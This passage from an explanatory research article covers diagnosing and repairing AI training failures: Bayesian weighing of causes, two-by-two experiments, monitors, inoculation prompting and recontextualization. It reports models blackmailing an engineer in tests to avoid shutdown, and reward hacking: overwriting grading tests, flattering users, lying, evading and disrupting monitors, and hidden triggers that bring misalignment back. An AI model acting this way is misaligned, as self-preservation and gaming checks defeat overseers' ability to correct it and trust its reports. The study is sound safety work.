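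Karvonen and colleagues then showed an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading activations did not improve the agent's predictions, although all three had helped in games with planted goals. The tools' output usually included references to both the feature the edit targeted and the behaviour, but almost never a link between them. One tool's descriptions included a causal link for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

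The result is another reason to try altering a suspicious feature before giving it much weight. It doesn't show that internal evidence is useless, because the agent could already read the conversation and wasn't allowed to alter the activations. Editing prompts is also cheap, since a full investigation of one behaviour cost about one or two dollars.

### Updating over the causal patterns

Once the engineer has some idea of how reliable her tests are, she can combine the results using Bayes' rule. She gives each causal pattern a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability of each result if that pattern were true, and rescales the products so they add up to 1.

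In a hypothetical case, retraining with a corrected reward removes the failure, but the original policy also fails in situations where the flawed reward never applied.

| Pattern | Prior | Chance that retraining removes the failure | Chance that it appears where the reward never applied | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.063 | 0.22 |
| Disposition only | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0225 | 0.08 |
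| Both needed | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.189 | 0.67 |
| Either enough | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.03 |

None of the probabilities is 0 or 1, because training is partly random and a habit may or may not carry over to new situations.

With only the retraining result, the engineer would think "reward only" most likely, at 51 percent. With only the shift result, she would favour "disposition only", at 38 percent. Together, the results make "both needed" most likely, at 67 percent, because a single cause easily explains one result but makes the other surprising. The apparent conflict is therefore evidence that both causes were needed, and she would lose that evidence by averaging the two verdicts or trusting only the "better" test.

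The table leaves out the possibility of a causal chain, in which the flawed reward created the habit. This explanation predicts the two results about as well as "both needed" does. If the engineer splits the prior of 0.30 equally between the two explanations, each has a probability of about 33 percent after the results are taken into account.

The conclusion also depends on the priors. If the engineer had given "both needed" a prior of 0.10 and scaled up the others to match, its probability would have risen to 34 percent, behind "reward only" at 44 percent. Two engineers could reasonably disagree here, so the priors and likelihoods are worth reporting along with the conclusion.

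### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if, given the true pattern, the result of one test doesn't make the other result any more or less likely. This condition often fails, for example when two tests use the same prompts or the same AI judge, or when the model recognizes both as tests.

Suppose the engineer asks a second judge to read the transcripts from her shift test, and the judge agrees that the model is pursuing an unintended goal. This confirms only what the transcripts contain. If the test situations were badly chosen, both readings will be wrong. She would therefore overcount the evidence if she treated the second reading as a new test with the same likelihoods as the shift test, which would lower "reward only" from 22 to 7 percent and raise "both needed" to 77 percent.

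Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, put a mathematical limit on what an additional tool can contribute. An auditor tries to predict a model's decision Y on a new input X. She already has a record D of the model's earlier answers and its own explanation V, and she considers adding the output W of an internal tool. The best possible improvement in her accuracy satisfies

improvement ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

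where I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reveals about Y beyond what D, V and X already reveal. If I is 0.02 in natural-log units, the improvement can't exceed 10 percentage points. If the tool only repeats what the auditor could have learned from the answers and the explanation, I is zero and so is the improvement.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 720 small models that they had trained to follow hidden decision rules, such as when to buy a car. When a model's explanation of its rule was truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any tool for examining its internals. When the explanation was missing or false, methods that traced which inputs most affected the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Several other internal tools gave no reliable benefit.

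One investigation can also influence another. In AuditBench, investigators who read reports from the automated search questioned the model about a third as often as those who had only chat. Half of them used those questions to check ideas taken from the reports. An investigator who has read a report and agrees with it hasn't produced a second independent finding. To get one, the engineer needs to test the model in new situations, preferably with another judge and an investigator who hasn't seen the first result. If that isn't possible, she should estimate how likely the results are together instead of multiplying their separate probabilities.

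### The two-by-two experiment

The best way to settle the question is to vary the reward and the disposition separately. The engineer trains the original starting model and a version without the suspected disposition, each with the flawed reward and, in a separate run, with the corrected one. She already has the original model trained with the flawed reward, and a retraining test gives her the same model trained with the corrected reward, so only the runs without the suspected disposition are new.

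All five patterns fail in the original combination. They differ in the other three:

| Pattern | Original model, corrected reward | Clean model, flawed reward | Clean model, corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | No failure | Failure | No failure |
| Disposition only | Failure | No failure | No failure |
| Both needed | No failure | No failure | No failure |
| Either enough | Failure | Failure | No failure |
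| Chain | No failure | Failure | No failure |

The rows for "reward only" and the chain are identical, because in both cases the flawed reward produces the failure without any contribution from the starting model. The two-by-two experiment therefore can't distinguish them, but a shift test can, since a habit created by the reward should persist where it isn't rewarded.

If the clean model fails in the final column, the engineer has missed a cause. Real results will be failure rates rather than yes or no, and the engineer can calculate the interaction from them as before.

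Estimating the interaction takes more runs than comparing two combinations. If results vary equally in all four combinations, the standard error of the interaction is √2 times that of the difference between two combinations. Estimating it as precisely therefore takes twice as many runs per combination, or four times as many in total. Suppose failure rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the engineer trains three models per combination. The standard error of the interaction is then about 11.5 points, so she would easily detect the 47-point interaction from the earlier example, but not one of 10 points.

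In the Bayesian example, the most useful next run is the clean model with the flawed reward. Suppose this run fails with probability 0.9 if the reward alone is enough to cause failure, and 0.1 otherwise. A run without failure would then raise "both needed" from 67 to 86 percent. A failure would lower it to 22 percent and make "reward only" the most likely explanation, at 67 percent. A failure should also make the engineer consider a chain, because the original policy failed even where the reward never applied.

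Creating the clean model is often the hardest part. An earlier checkpoint works if the disposition arose at a known stage, but repeating that stage without the suspected examples is better. A model from another family differs in so many other ways that a difference in failure rates would be hard to attribute to the disposition. The experiments with o3-mini and with the editable number puzzles came close to a full two-by-two design, but a company rarely has such a pair of starting models for a failure it discovers after release.

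### What can stand in for full retraining?

Retraining a large model even once just to diagnose a failure is often too expensive for developers. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) examines substitutes for retraining and argues that each saves computing power by relying on an extra assumption.

The engineer can run all four combinations on a small model, with several seeds each. The results will show what caused the failure in the small model, but they may not carry over to the large one. For example, a small model might be unable to find a loophole that the large one exploits. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) tried to stay closer to the original model by cutting down DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which contains many specialized subnetworks called experts. A version with 64 experts followed the original's reward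 during training more closely than one with 32. That is encouraging, but two models can earn similar rewards and still misbehave in different ways.

The settings for small runs can also affect the diagnosis. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that very small learning steps make the results of small runs vary less, which lets developers rank datasets without repeating every run. But in the multiplication experiment with the faulty checker, the size of the learning step strongly affected how much harm the checker did. An engineer who follows the advice about small steps could therefore measure the wrong effect, even if the results are very consistent.

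A researcher can also train the full-size model for a shorter time, either by continuing from a late checkpoint or by fine-tuning the finished model. This avoids relying on a smaller model, but it may measure something other than the effect of the original training. In an example from privacy research, König and colleagues note that a model leaks more private data when it is fine-tuned on that data repeatedly than when it is trained on it once during pretraining. When a failure has two causes, starting late adds another problem, because the policy may already have learned the behavior.

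Comparing existing models requires no training, but released models that differ in their rewards usually also differ in their data and age.

Influence functions can help trace a failure to training examples. They estimate how training on a particular example changed a model, without retraining it. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) applied them to select examples that made models more or less misaligned when used for training. But the method could not show how different types of examples interact, which an engineer who suspects two causes needs to know.

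Tracing is also easy to misjudge in reinforcement learning. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour in a small Qwen model and tried to find the training steps that had taught it. Ranking the steps only by the size of their updates, without considering the behaviour, did more than four times better than chance. In two of three runs, it matched or beat the best method that took the behaviour into account. A tracing method should therefore beat this ranking before anyone relies on it.

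A sensible compromise is to narrow down the patterns with tests that take little compute, run the two-by-two on a small model, and then train only the most informative combination at full size. If the large model behaves differently from the small one, the engineer will at least find out before she bases a repair on the small model's result.

### Why did Claude blackmail people in tests?

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed diagnosis of one serious failure. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and other companies' models behaved similarly. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, began with three hypotheses:

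- The training meant to make Claude behave well had accidentally encouraged blackmail.
- Claude had generalized badly from other training, such as training to improve its capabilities.
- Safety training had gaps, so in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, when it learned from large amounts of text.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible for Claude 4's behavior in the blackmail scenarios. Nearly all of its safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, whereas the scenarios had Claude acting on its own with tools. They think that Claude treated such a scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in fiction to act. This explanation involves both safety training and pretraining, since a gap in safety training would do much less harm if pretraining had left Claude with better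 expectations of how an AI acts.

Several experiments support the idea that safety training mainly shaped the character called Claude. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. However, it still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude.

Another experiment changed the disposition directly. The researchers trained a model, before its chat training, on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. The stories were not about blackmail, but training on a large, well-constructed set of these texts lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

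The researchers also trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down unethical opportunities much like those in the tests. This lowered its average misbehaviour rate only from 22 to 15 percent across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training instead on answers that explained the ethical reasons for refusing lowered the rate to about 3 percent. Limiting every dataset to 8,000 examples gave similar results, so the improvement wasn't just due to more data.

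A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised *users* facing ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. Claude rewrote the answers in this set to fit the constitution better, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

Finally, the researchers tested the gap itself by adding descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions to safety exercises based on ordinary chat. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering them. With these additions, the model's behaviour on the blackmail-style tests improved faster during training, by a small but significant margin.

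### Does a cure that works reveal the cause?

The stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, but that doesn't prove that bad expectations from pretraining caused the blackmail, because good training in one place can make up for a fault in another. The reduction is a fall of about 2.1 in log-odds. According to the formula for reward training, lowering the starting model's log-odds by 2.1 would have the same effect on a 65 percent failure rate whether the starting model or a flawed reward had made the rate high.

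Training on examples close to the test shows the problem even more clearly, because it can mostly remove the behavior the test measures while leaving other misbehavior in place. Such training reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate almost to zero, but the model still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those examples.

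A fix is better evidence about the cause of a failure when it changes only the suspected fault and wouldn't be expected to work if a rival explanation were true. By that standard, the added tool descriptions are more informative than the stories. They made the training situations more varied without changing the requests, and that variety should help if narrow training was part of the problem. But the effect was small, so this experiment can't show that narrow training accounted for most of the blackmail.

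Kutasov and colleagues have another argument against the first two hypotheses. They took four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had trained on documents about the constitution, and gave all four reinforcement learning in environments meant to make them harmless. Those three kept their advantage, and even the ordinary version improved. If the reinforcement learning encouraged misbehaviour, one would expect the models to get worse.

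That argument counts against a reward that strongly favoured blackmail in those environments, but it doesn't rule out a flawed reward. Suppose a correct reward would have lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 5 percent, while the actual one lowered it to 30. The model would have improved during training, yet the flawed reward would still have caused many of the remaining failures. Different rewards can also push the blackmail rate in opposite directions, and the overall trend shows only which effect was stronger.

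The experiment provides even less evidence about the second hypothesis, because it used only environments aimed at harmlessness. A model could improve in those environments and still get worse in ones that reward finishing a task by any means. Anthropic had also improved its rewards and environments since Claude 4, so evidence from a later run applies to the original failure only if the relevant rewards were similar.

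The reward may have been part of the problem. When the researchers selected training examples by their scores from the preference model, the learned reward that Anthropic used in training from human feedback, the result was even worse than the fall from 22 to 15 percent. They believe that the preference model, like Claude, was poor at recognising good behaviour in these scenarios. If so, the lack of these scenarios in training may have hidden a fault in the reward, and adding them to reinforcement learning with the same reward might not have helped much.

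There is good evidence that Claude's prior disposition and the narrow safety training both mattered, and weaker evidence that the rewards did not. The four-version experiment varied the disposition but kept the reward the same, so it covered only half of a two-by-two design. Completing the design would mean training the ordinary version and a version with the constitutional documents on blackmail-style scenarios, each once with the old preference model as the reward and once with a corrected one. Kutasov and colleagues already recommend a similar check for a suspect environment, which is to train with and without it.

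## Which fix should be chosen when both causes are at work?

Anthropic greatly reduced Claude's misbehaviour in its blackmail-style tests by training Claude to advise users on ethical dilemmas, even though nobody had established how much the rewards had contributed to it. A repair can work without targeting the largest cause, so an engineer choosing one needs to know how many failures it will prevent, what it will cost and what else it will change in the model.

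### What to repair in each pattern

For three of the patterns, the failure rates worked out earlier show what each repair would achieve:

| Pattern | No repair | Repair only the reward | Repair only the disposition | Repair both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 92% | 1% | 1% | 0.001% |
| Either enough | over 99% | 90% | 92% | 1% |
| Each adds to the other | 83% | 20% | 17% | 1% |

When a failure occurs only if both faults are present, fixing either one prevents it, so the engineer should choose the easier and more reliable fix. Correcting a few lines of reward code is usually easier than changing what a model learned in pretraining. But a bias shared by thousands of human raters may be harder to remove than a habit the model learned from one dataset. She should keep a record of the fault she leaves in place, because it can still cause trouble later, for example if a colleague trains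 the same starting model on another flawed reward.

When either fault alone is enough to cause the failure, she needs to repair both. Repairing only one leaves at least 90 percent of the answers bad, so if she can afford only one repair, the money is probably better spent on something else.

When each fault adds to the other, the choice depends on the failure rate she can tolerate. Either repair alone would meet a limit of 25 percent, but a limit of 5 percent requires both unless the repaired reward scores the bad answer below the good one instead of scoring them equally. According to the formula, a reward gap of −1.6 times β would bring a starting model that gives the bad answer 20 percent of the time down to 5 percent. If she left the flawed reward in place, she would need a starting model that gives the bad answer only about 0.26 percent of the time to reach 5 percent.

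In a chain, correcting the reward protects only future models. The engineer also has to remove the habit from existing models and from any training data those models wrote, or it may come back, as the goblins did in GPT-5.5. Bhalla and colleagues had a similar problem. They filtered examples of questionable fan fiction out of a preference dataset, but training on the filtered data still made the model somewhat more inclined to write it. They then found a much larger cluster of such examples in the data from an earlier training stage.

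### Correcting the reward

The most direct way to correct a flawed reward is to close its loopholes, for example by preventing the model from editing the tests that grade it. When developers can't close every loophole, they can add a monitor that lowers the reward when it detects cheating during training. The monitor may be another language model or a probe, which is a simple classifier applied to the activations of the model being trained.

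*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* tested monitors on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The model could score well by overwriting tests in a coding task, flattering users in a medical chat or making things up in a biography. In the coding task, models sometimes learned to evade even highly accurate monitors. The researchers used these results to design better monitors for the other two tasks, which reduced reward hacking to zero, compared with 70–100 percent under simpler monitors.

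Adding easier problems also reduced cheating, perhaps because the model could then earn more reward by solving problems honestly. For example, suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of cheats, which earn nothing, while an undetected cheat earns as much as a correct solution. Cheating then earns 10 percent of the full reward on average. If the model can honestly solve only 5 percent of the problems, cheating earns twice as much as honest attempts, but if it can solve half of them, honest attempts earn five times as much as cheating.

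Preventing cheating doesn't have to make a model less capable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared penalties and other methods in a coding task and a medical chat. With the best of these methods, models performed about as well as models trained without a loophole to exploit.

### Widening the training situations

If the reward is right but the training situations don't distinguish the intended goal from a substitute, the engineer needs situations that do. Placing the coin randomly solved this problem in CoinRun, but the researchers already knew that the coin's position was the cause. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies a way to find such situations without knowing the substitute goal in advance.

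The method uses regret, which is the best score that any policy could expect in a level minus the score that the agent's policy can expect:

regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is the level, π is the agent's policy, V is the expected score, and the maximum is over all possible policies π′. A second program searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. A mouse that always runs to one corner of a maze has no regret while the cheese is there. Regret rises when the program moves the cheese, so the program keeps choosing such mazes until the mouse goes for the cheese. Choosing levels by low scores would work less well, because every policy scores badly in an unsolvable maze.

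Ordinary training maximizes the average score, which gives rare levels little weight. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is outside the corner in one maze out of 1,000. A mouse that ignores the cheese and always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that gets within 0.001 of the best possible score may never correct this behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They also proved that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret will score within ε of the best possible score on any new mixture of the same levels. In their experiments, existing regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralization better than ordinary training, but did not always prevent it.

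The method assumes that the reward is reliable in the levels the program chooses, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases. If both faults are present, widening the training could make things worse, because the program would look for levels where the agent doesn't yet do what the flawed reward favours. The engineer should first check how the reward scores good and bad behaviour in the new situations, because those scores may be as wrong as the ones Anthropic's preference model apparently gave in the blackmail scenarios.

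### Asking for the bad behaviour

A less obvious fix is to ask for the bad behaviour during training. In one experiment from *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programs that passed the visible test by cheating. They added an instruction to each training prompt asking for a program that would pass that test but fail on other inputs, then left the instruction out when they used the model. Because the instruction already prompts the model to cheat, training is less likely to make cheating its default.

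Suppose a model cheats 5 percent of the time normally and 90 percent of the time when asked to, and 95 percent of the training examples contain cheating. To match the examples, training has to raise the log-odds of cheating by 5.9 if the training prompts don't ask for cheating, but by only 0.7 if they do. The smaller change leaves less to carry over to ordinary prompts.

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on cheating in code, agreement with wrong maths answers, rude replies on Reddit and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. It reduced the bad behaviour in all four without much loss of the intended skills. In one coding experiment, every training example showed cheating, but with two of the four instructions they tried, the model coded better than before training.

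Finding a good instruction takes some trial and error. Instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour before training usually worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. In the maths task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

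The most encouraging results come from Anthropic. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers found inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in production reinforcement learning, and that the company has begun using it to train Claude.

Golechha and colleagues at AISI found no such clear benefit. They trained Olmo 7B six times with different prompt wordings, which ranged from asking it not to hack the reward to asking it to. The model learned to cheat in all six runs, and did so soonest when asked to. Inoculation is supposed to keep cheating from spreading beyond the training prompt, not to prevent it during training, so this result doesn't count against it. But the highest rates of framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor came from runs with inoculation prompts.

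The team ran each wording only once, though, and its other results had varied a lot with the random seed. The experiment is a good reason to test inoculation prompting before relying on it, but weak evidence that it does harm.

An instruction also can't help if the model can't or won't follow it. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the instruction with a small set of extra weights trained to produce the bad behaviour. They attached these weights during the main training and removed them afterwards. In three tests where instructions couldn't reliably produce the behaviour, such as hate speech from a model trained to refuse it, the adapters were among the best methods and inoculation prompting was among the worst. Across all nine tests, the results were too uncertain to show how much better the adapters were.

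Attempts to inoculate a model earlier in training have worked less well. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) taught a 120-billion-parameter model that an invented word marked situations where AIs were allowed to misbehave. They then put the word in the prompts while training the model on risky advice. When tested without the word, the model gave risky advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model that hadn't learned its meaning. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked better, and the benefit of the invented word did not carry over reliably to models of other sizes. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not inoculate models against emergent misalignment from reward hacking.

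### Recontextualization

Recontextualization reverses the prompt change that taught a model to cheat even though it was trained on honest answers. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) have the model answer under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and score the answers with the usual reward. They then train the model as if it had given those answers to a more permissive prompt. Good answers teach the model to behave well even when the prompt permits misbehaviour, and bad answers reinforce misbehaviour only under such prompts.

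One of their tests used a lie detector that caught only 70 percent of lies. With its help they trained a reward model to score undetected lies highest, then honest answers, then detected lies. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on this reward using several pairs of prompts. The model answered under one prompt, such as "be honest to the user", and was trained on those answers under another, such as "lie to the user". All four recontextualized versions lied less and earned more reward from honest answers than the versions trained in the standard way. Telling the model to be honest throughout training was less effective.

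The version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 reports that the method also kept models from learning to overwrite the code that evaluated them, write special cases for incorrect tests, flatter users, or write for the grading criteria at the expense of quality. In the last case, a general invitation to overfit worked better than a description of the specific cheat, so developers may not need to know exactly what is wrong with their reward.

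None of this changed the flawed reward. So an engineer who finds that a reward caused a failure doesn't have to correct the reward, which may be harder. If human raters prefer flattery, for example, new ratings will probably favour it too.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes another fix that leaves the reward unchanged. During training, it penalizes changes in how the model predicts the words of the prompt, but lets the model's answers change freely. In three tasks, this kept cheating below 3 percent, compared with up to 100 percent in standard training. Swapping prompt activations between models could also transfer or reduce cheating, which suggests that much of the problem lies in how a model interprets the task.

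Models trained with recontextualization followed instructions somewhat less well in some tests, perhaps because the answers they learned from didn't follow the altered prompts. Azarbal and colleagues also worry that the method could become less effective over long training runs, although they have not seen this happen.

### Filtering, steering and reward shaping

Bhalla and colleagues compared inoculation prompting with three other ways to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait:

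- Data filtering removes the examples, or just the words, that express the trait.
- Activation steering pushes the model's activations towards the trait during training, so that training doesn't have to teach it, and stops afterwards.
- Reward shaping subtracts a score for the trait from the reward, giving r′(x,y) = r(x,y) − λ·s(x,y), where s measures how strongly the answer shows the trait and λ sets the size of the correction.

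The researchers first planted five traits in Llama 3.1 8B, including cheerfulness and a habit of mentioning goblins, by altering 5 percent of the examples at two stages of training. All four methods substantially reduced these traits, but filtering individual words was less reliable for traits like cheerfulness, which are not tied to particular words.

The methods performed less evenly on a real preference dataset. Reward shaping and word filtering worked best for reducing excessive formatting, but correcting one habit, such as bold type, often also reduced others, such as emojis. Training on this dataset had also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave such inconsistent results on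 this problem that the researchers left it out of the comparison.

Reward shaping can also compensate for a bad starting model, because a large enough λ makes the reward penalize the trait. In the worked example, the correction has to reduce the reward gap by 3β to make the reward neutral, and by about 4.6β to meet the 5 percent limit.

But this did not work for sycophancy in general. Llama was already highly sycophantic before preference training, and the preference data contained few clearly sycophantic answers. Increasing λ only returned sycophancy to roughly its starting level, and very large values made the model less capable. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that a trait is hard to change when the data contains too little about it. An engineer would then do better to look at the earlier training that produced the trait.

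### When a fix hides the failure

Some fixes remove a failure from ordinary tests but leave it in situations that resemble the original training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. On standard questions unrelated to code, fewer than 0.4 percent of answers were misaligned, even when the mixture was 90 percent insecure code. But a model trained on a mixture with only 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time when a prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings.

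Training on harmless chat *after* the insecure code worked better. With 10,000 examples, misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared, and the coding prompt produced them 0.41 percent of the time.

Inoculation prompting can leave triggers too. After Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", even the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could bring out misaligned answers. That prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on harmful advice with the same instruction. Its misalignment rate was 1.2 percent with no system prompt and 48.1 percent when they used the instruction again.

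Anthropic may have got better results because its models learned from their own answers and wrote out their reasoning. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6 percent of the time if it had learned from another model's answers, and 11.6 percent if it had learned from its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers with reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. But these experiments trained models by imitation instead of reinforcement learning, so nobody yet knows how well they explain Anthropic's results.

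A small set of clean examples can reduce the problem. *Don't Inoculate Everything*, by Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), studied training sets in which 95 percent of the examples showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait. The researchers inoculated those examples, gave the clean 5 percent varied ordinary prompts, and repeated the clean examples until they made up a quarter of the training. In all six tests, the unwanted trait appeared less often under ordinary prompts than after standard inoculation. It still appeared more often on average than after training on entirely clean data.

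### How to check that the failure is gone

To find out whether a repair has only hidden a failure, the engineer should test the model with cues from the original training, including its subject, its format, any special instructions, and the opposite of those instructions. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, an inoculated model had learned a hidden persona alongside an instruction to adopt an unexpected character, and telling it *never* to adopt one could bring the persona back. The engineer should also give the same prompts to a comparable model without the bad training, since that model may also answer badly when asked to be evil.

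There are too many possible prompts to test them all, but Kwon and colleagues found that they could use the model's activations just before it answered to predict which ones would bring a failure back. The more these activations resembled those on the inoculated training examples, the more often the model misbehaved, with a correlation of 0.89 for the smaller Qwen model and 0.77 for the larger one. Similarity between the texts of the prompts predicted misbehaviour less well, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. The engineer could therefore use activations to rank a long list of prompts and test those most likely to bring the failure back, though the method has so far been tried on only two behaviours in one family of models.

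Detecting rare failures also requires many samples. If 0.41 percent of answers are misaligned, a sample of 100 answers will contain no misaligned ones about two thirds of the time. The engineer should also test models from several training runs, because one prompt brought back the hidden persona in up to 90 percent of answers from some copies of the model and in none from others.

These checks are much easier for a developer who has kept the training data. Dubiński and colleagues think someone who doesn't know what the bad data contained is unlikely to guess the triggers.

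### Choosing a repair before the diagnosis is certain

An engineer often has to choose a repair while several patterns are still plausible. She can compare the failure rates that each repair would leave if her diagnosis were wrong. The next table uses the probabilities from the earlier Bayesian example, with the 67 percent for "both needed" split equally between that pattern and a chain. It assumes the failure rate is 90 percent now, a suitable repair lowers it to 1 percent, and an unsuitable one changes nothing.

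| Pattern | Probability | Repair only the reward | Repair only the disposition | Repair both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 22% | 1% | 90% | 1% |
| Disposition only | 8% | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| Both needed | 33.5% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Chain | 33.5% | 1% | 90% | 1% |
| Either enough | 3% | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| Expected failure rate | | 10.8% | 53.1% | 1% |

If only one repair is possible, it should be to the reward. Repairing only the starting model's disposition is likely to be much less effective, mainly because the flawed reward would create the habit again when the causes form a chain. Making both repairs lowers the expected failure rate by 9.8 points more than repairing the reward alone. Whether the second repair is worthwhile depends on how harmful the failure is. It almost certainly would be for blackmail, but might not be for a habit of mentioning goblins.

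A fix can also do harm when nothing needed fixing. Azarbal and colleagues tested this for recontextualization with a lie detector that caught 95 percent of lies, which made the reward fairly sound. The model lied in 11.2 percent of answers before training, 4.4 percent after standard training and 6.0 percent after recontextualization. The 1.6-point difference between the two methods is about one and a half standard errors, so some or all of it may be chance. An increase that small is worth accepting for protection against a reward that might teach the model to lie. Wichers and colleagues also found no significant loss of performance when they used inoculation prompts on clean data, although the model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions.

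An engineer who isn't sure whether an example is clean should inoculate it. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues deliberately put examples of the unwanted trait among the clean ones, the trait appeared much more often under ordinary prompts, but inoculating clean examples by mistake made little difference.

She can also save money by correcting the reward first, testing the retrained model, and repairing the disposition only if the failure remains. In the example, she would need the second repair only 11 percent of the time. But if her test misses a remaining failure half the time, the expected failure rate is 5.9 percent instead of 1 percent. If a failure is serious and a repair might merely hide it, making both repairs from the start is safer.
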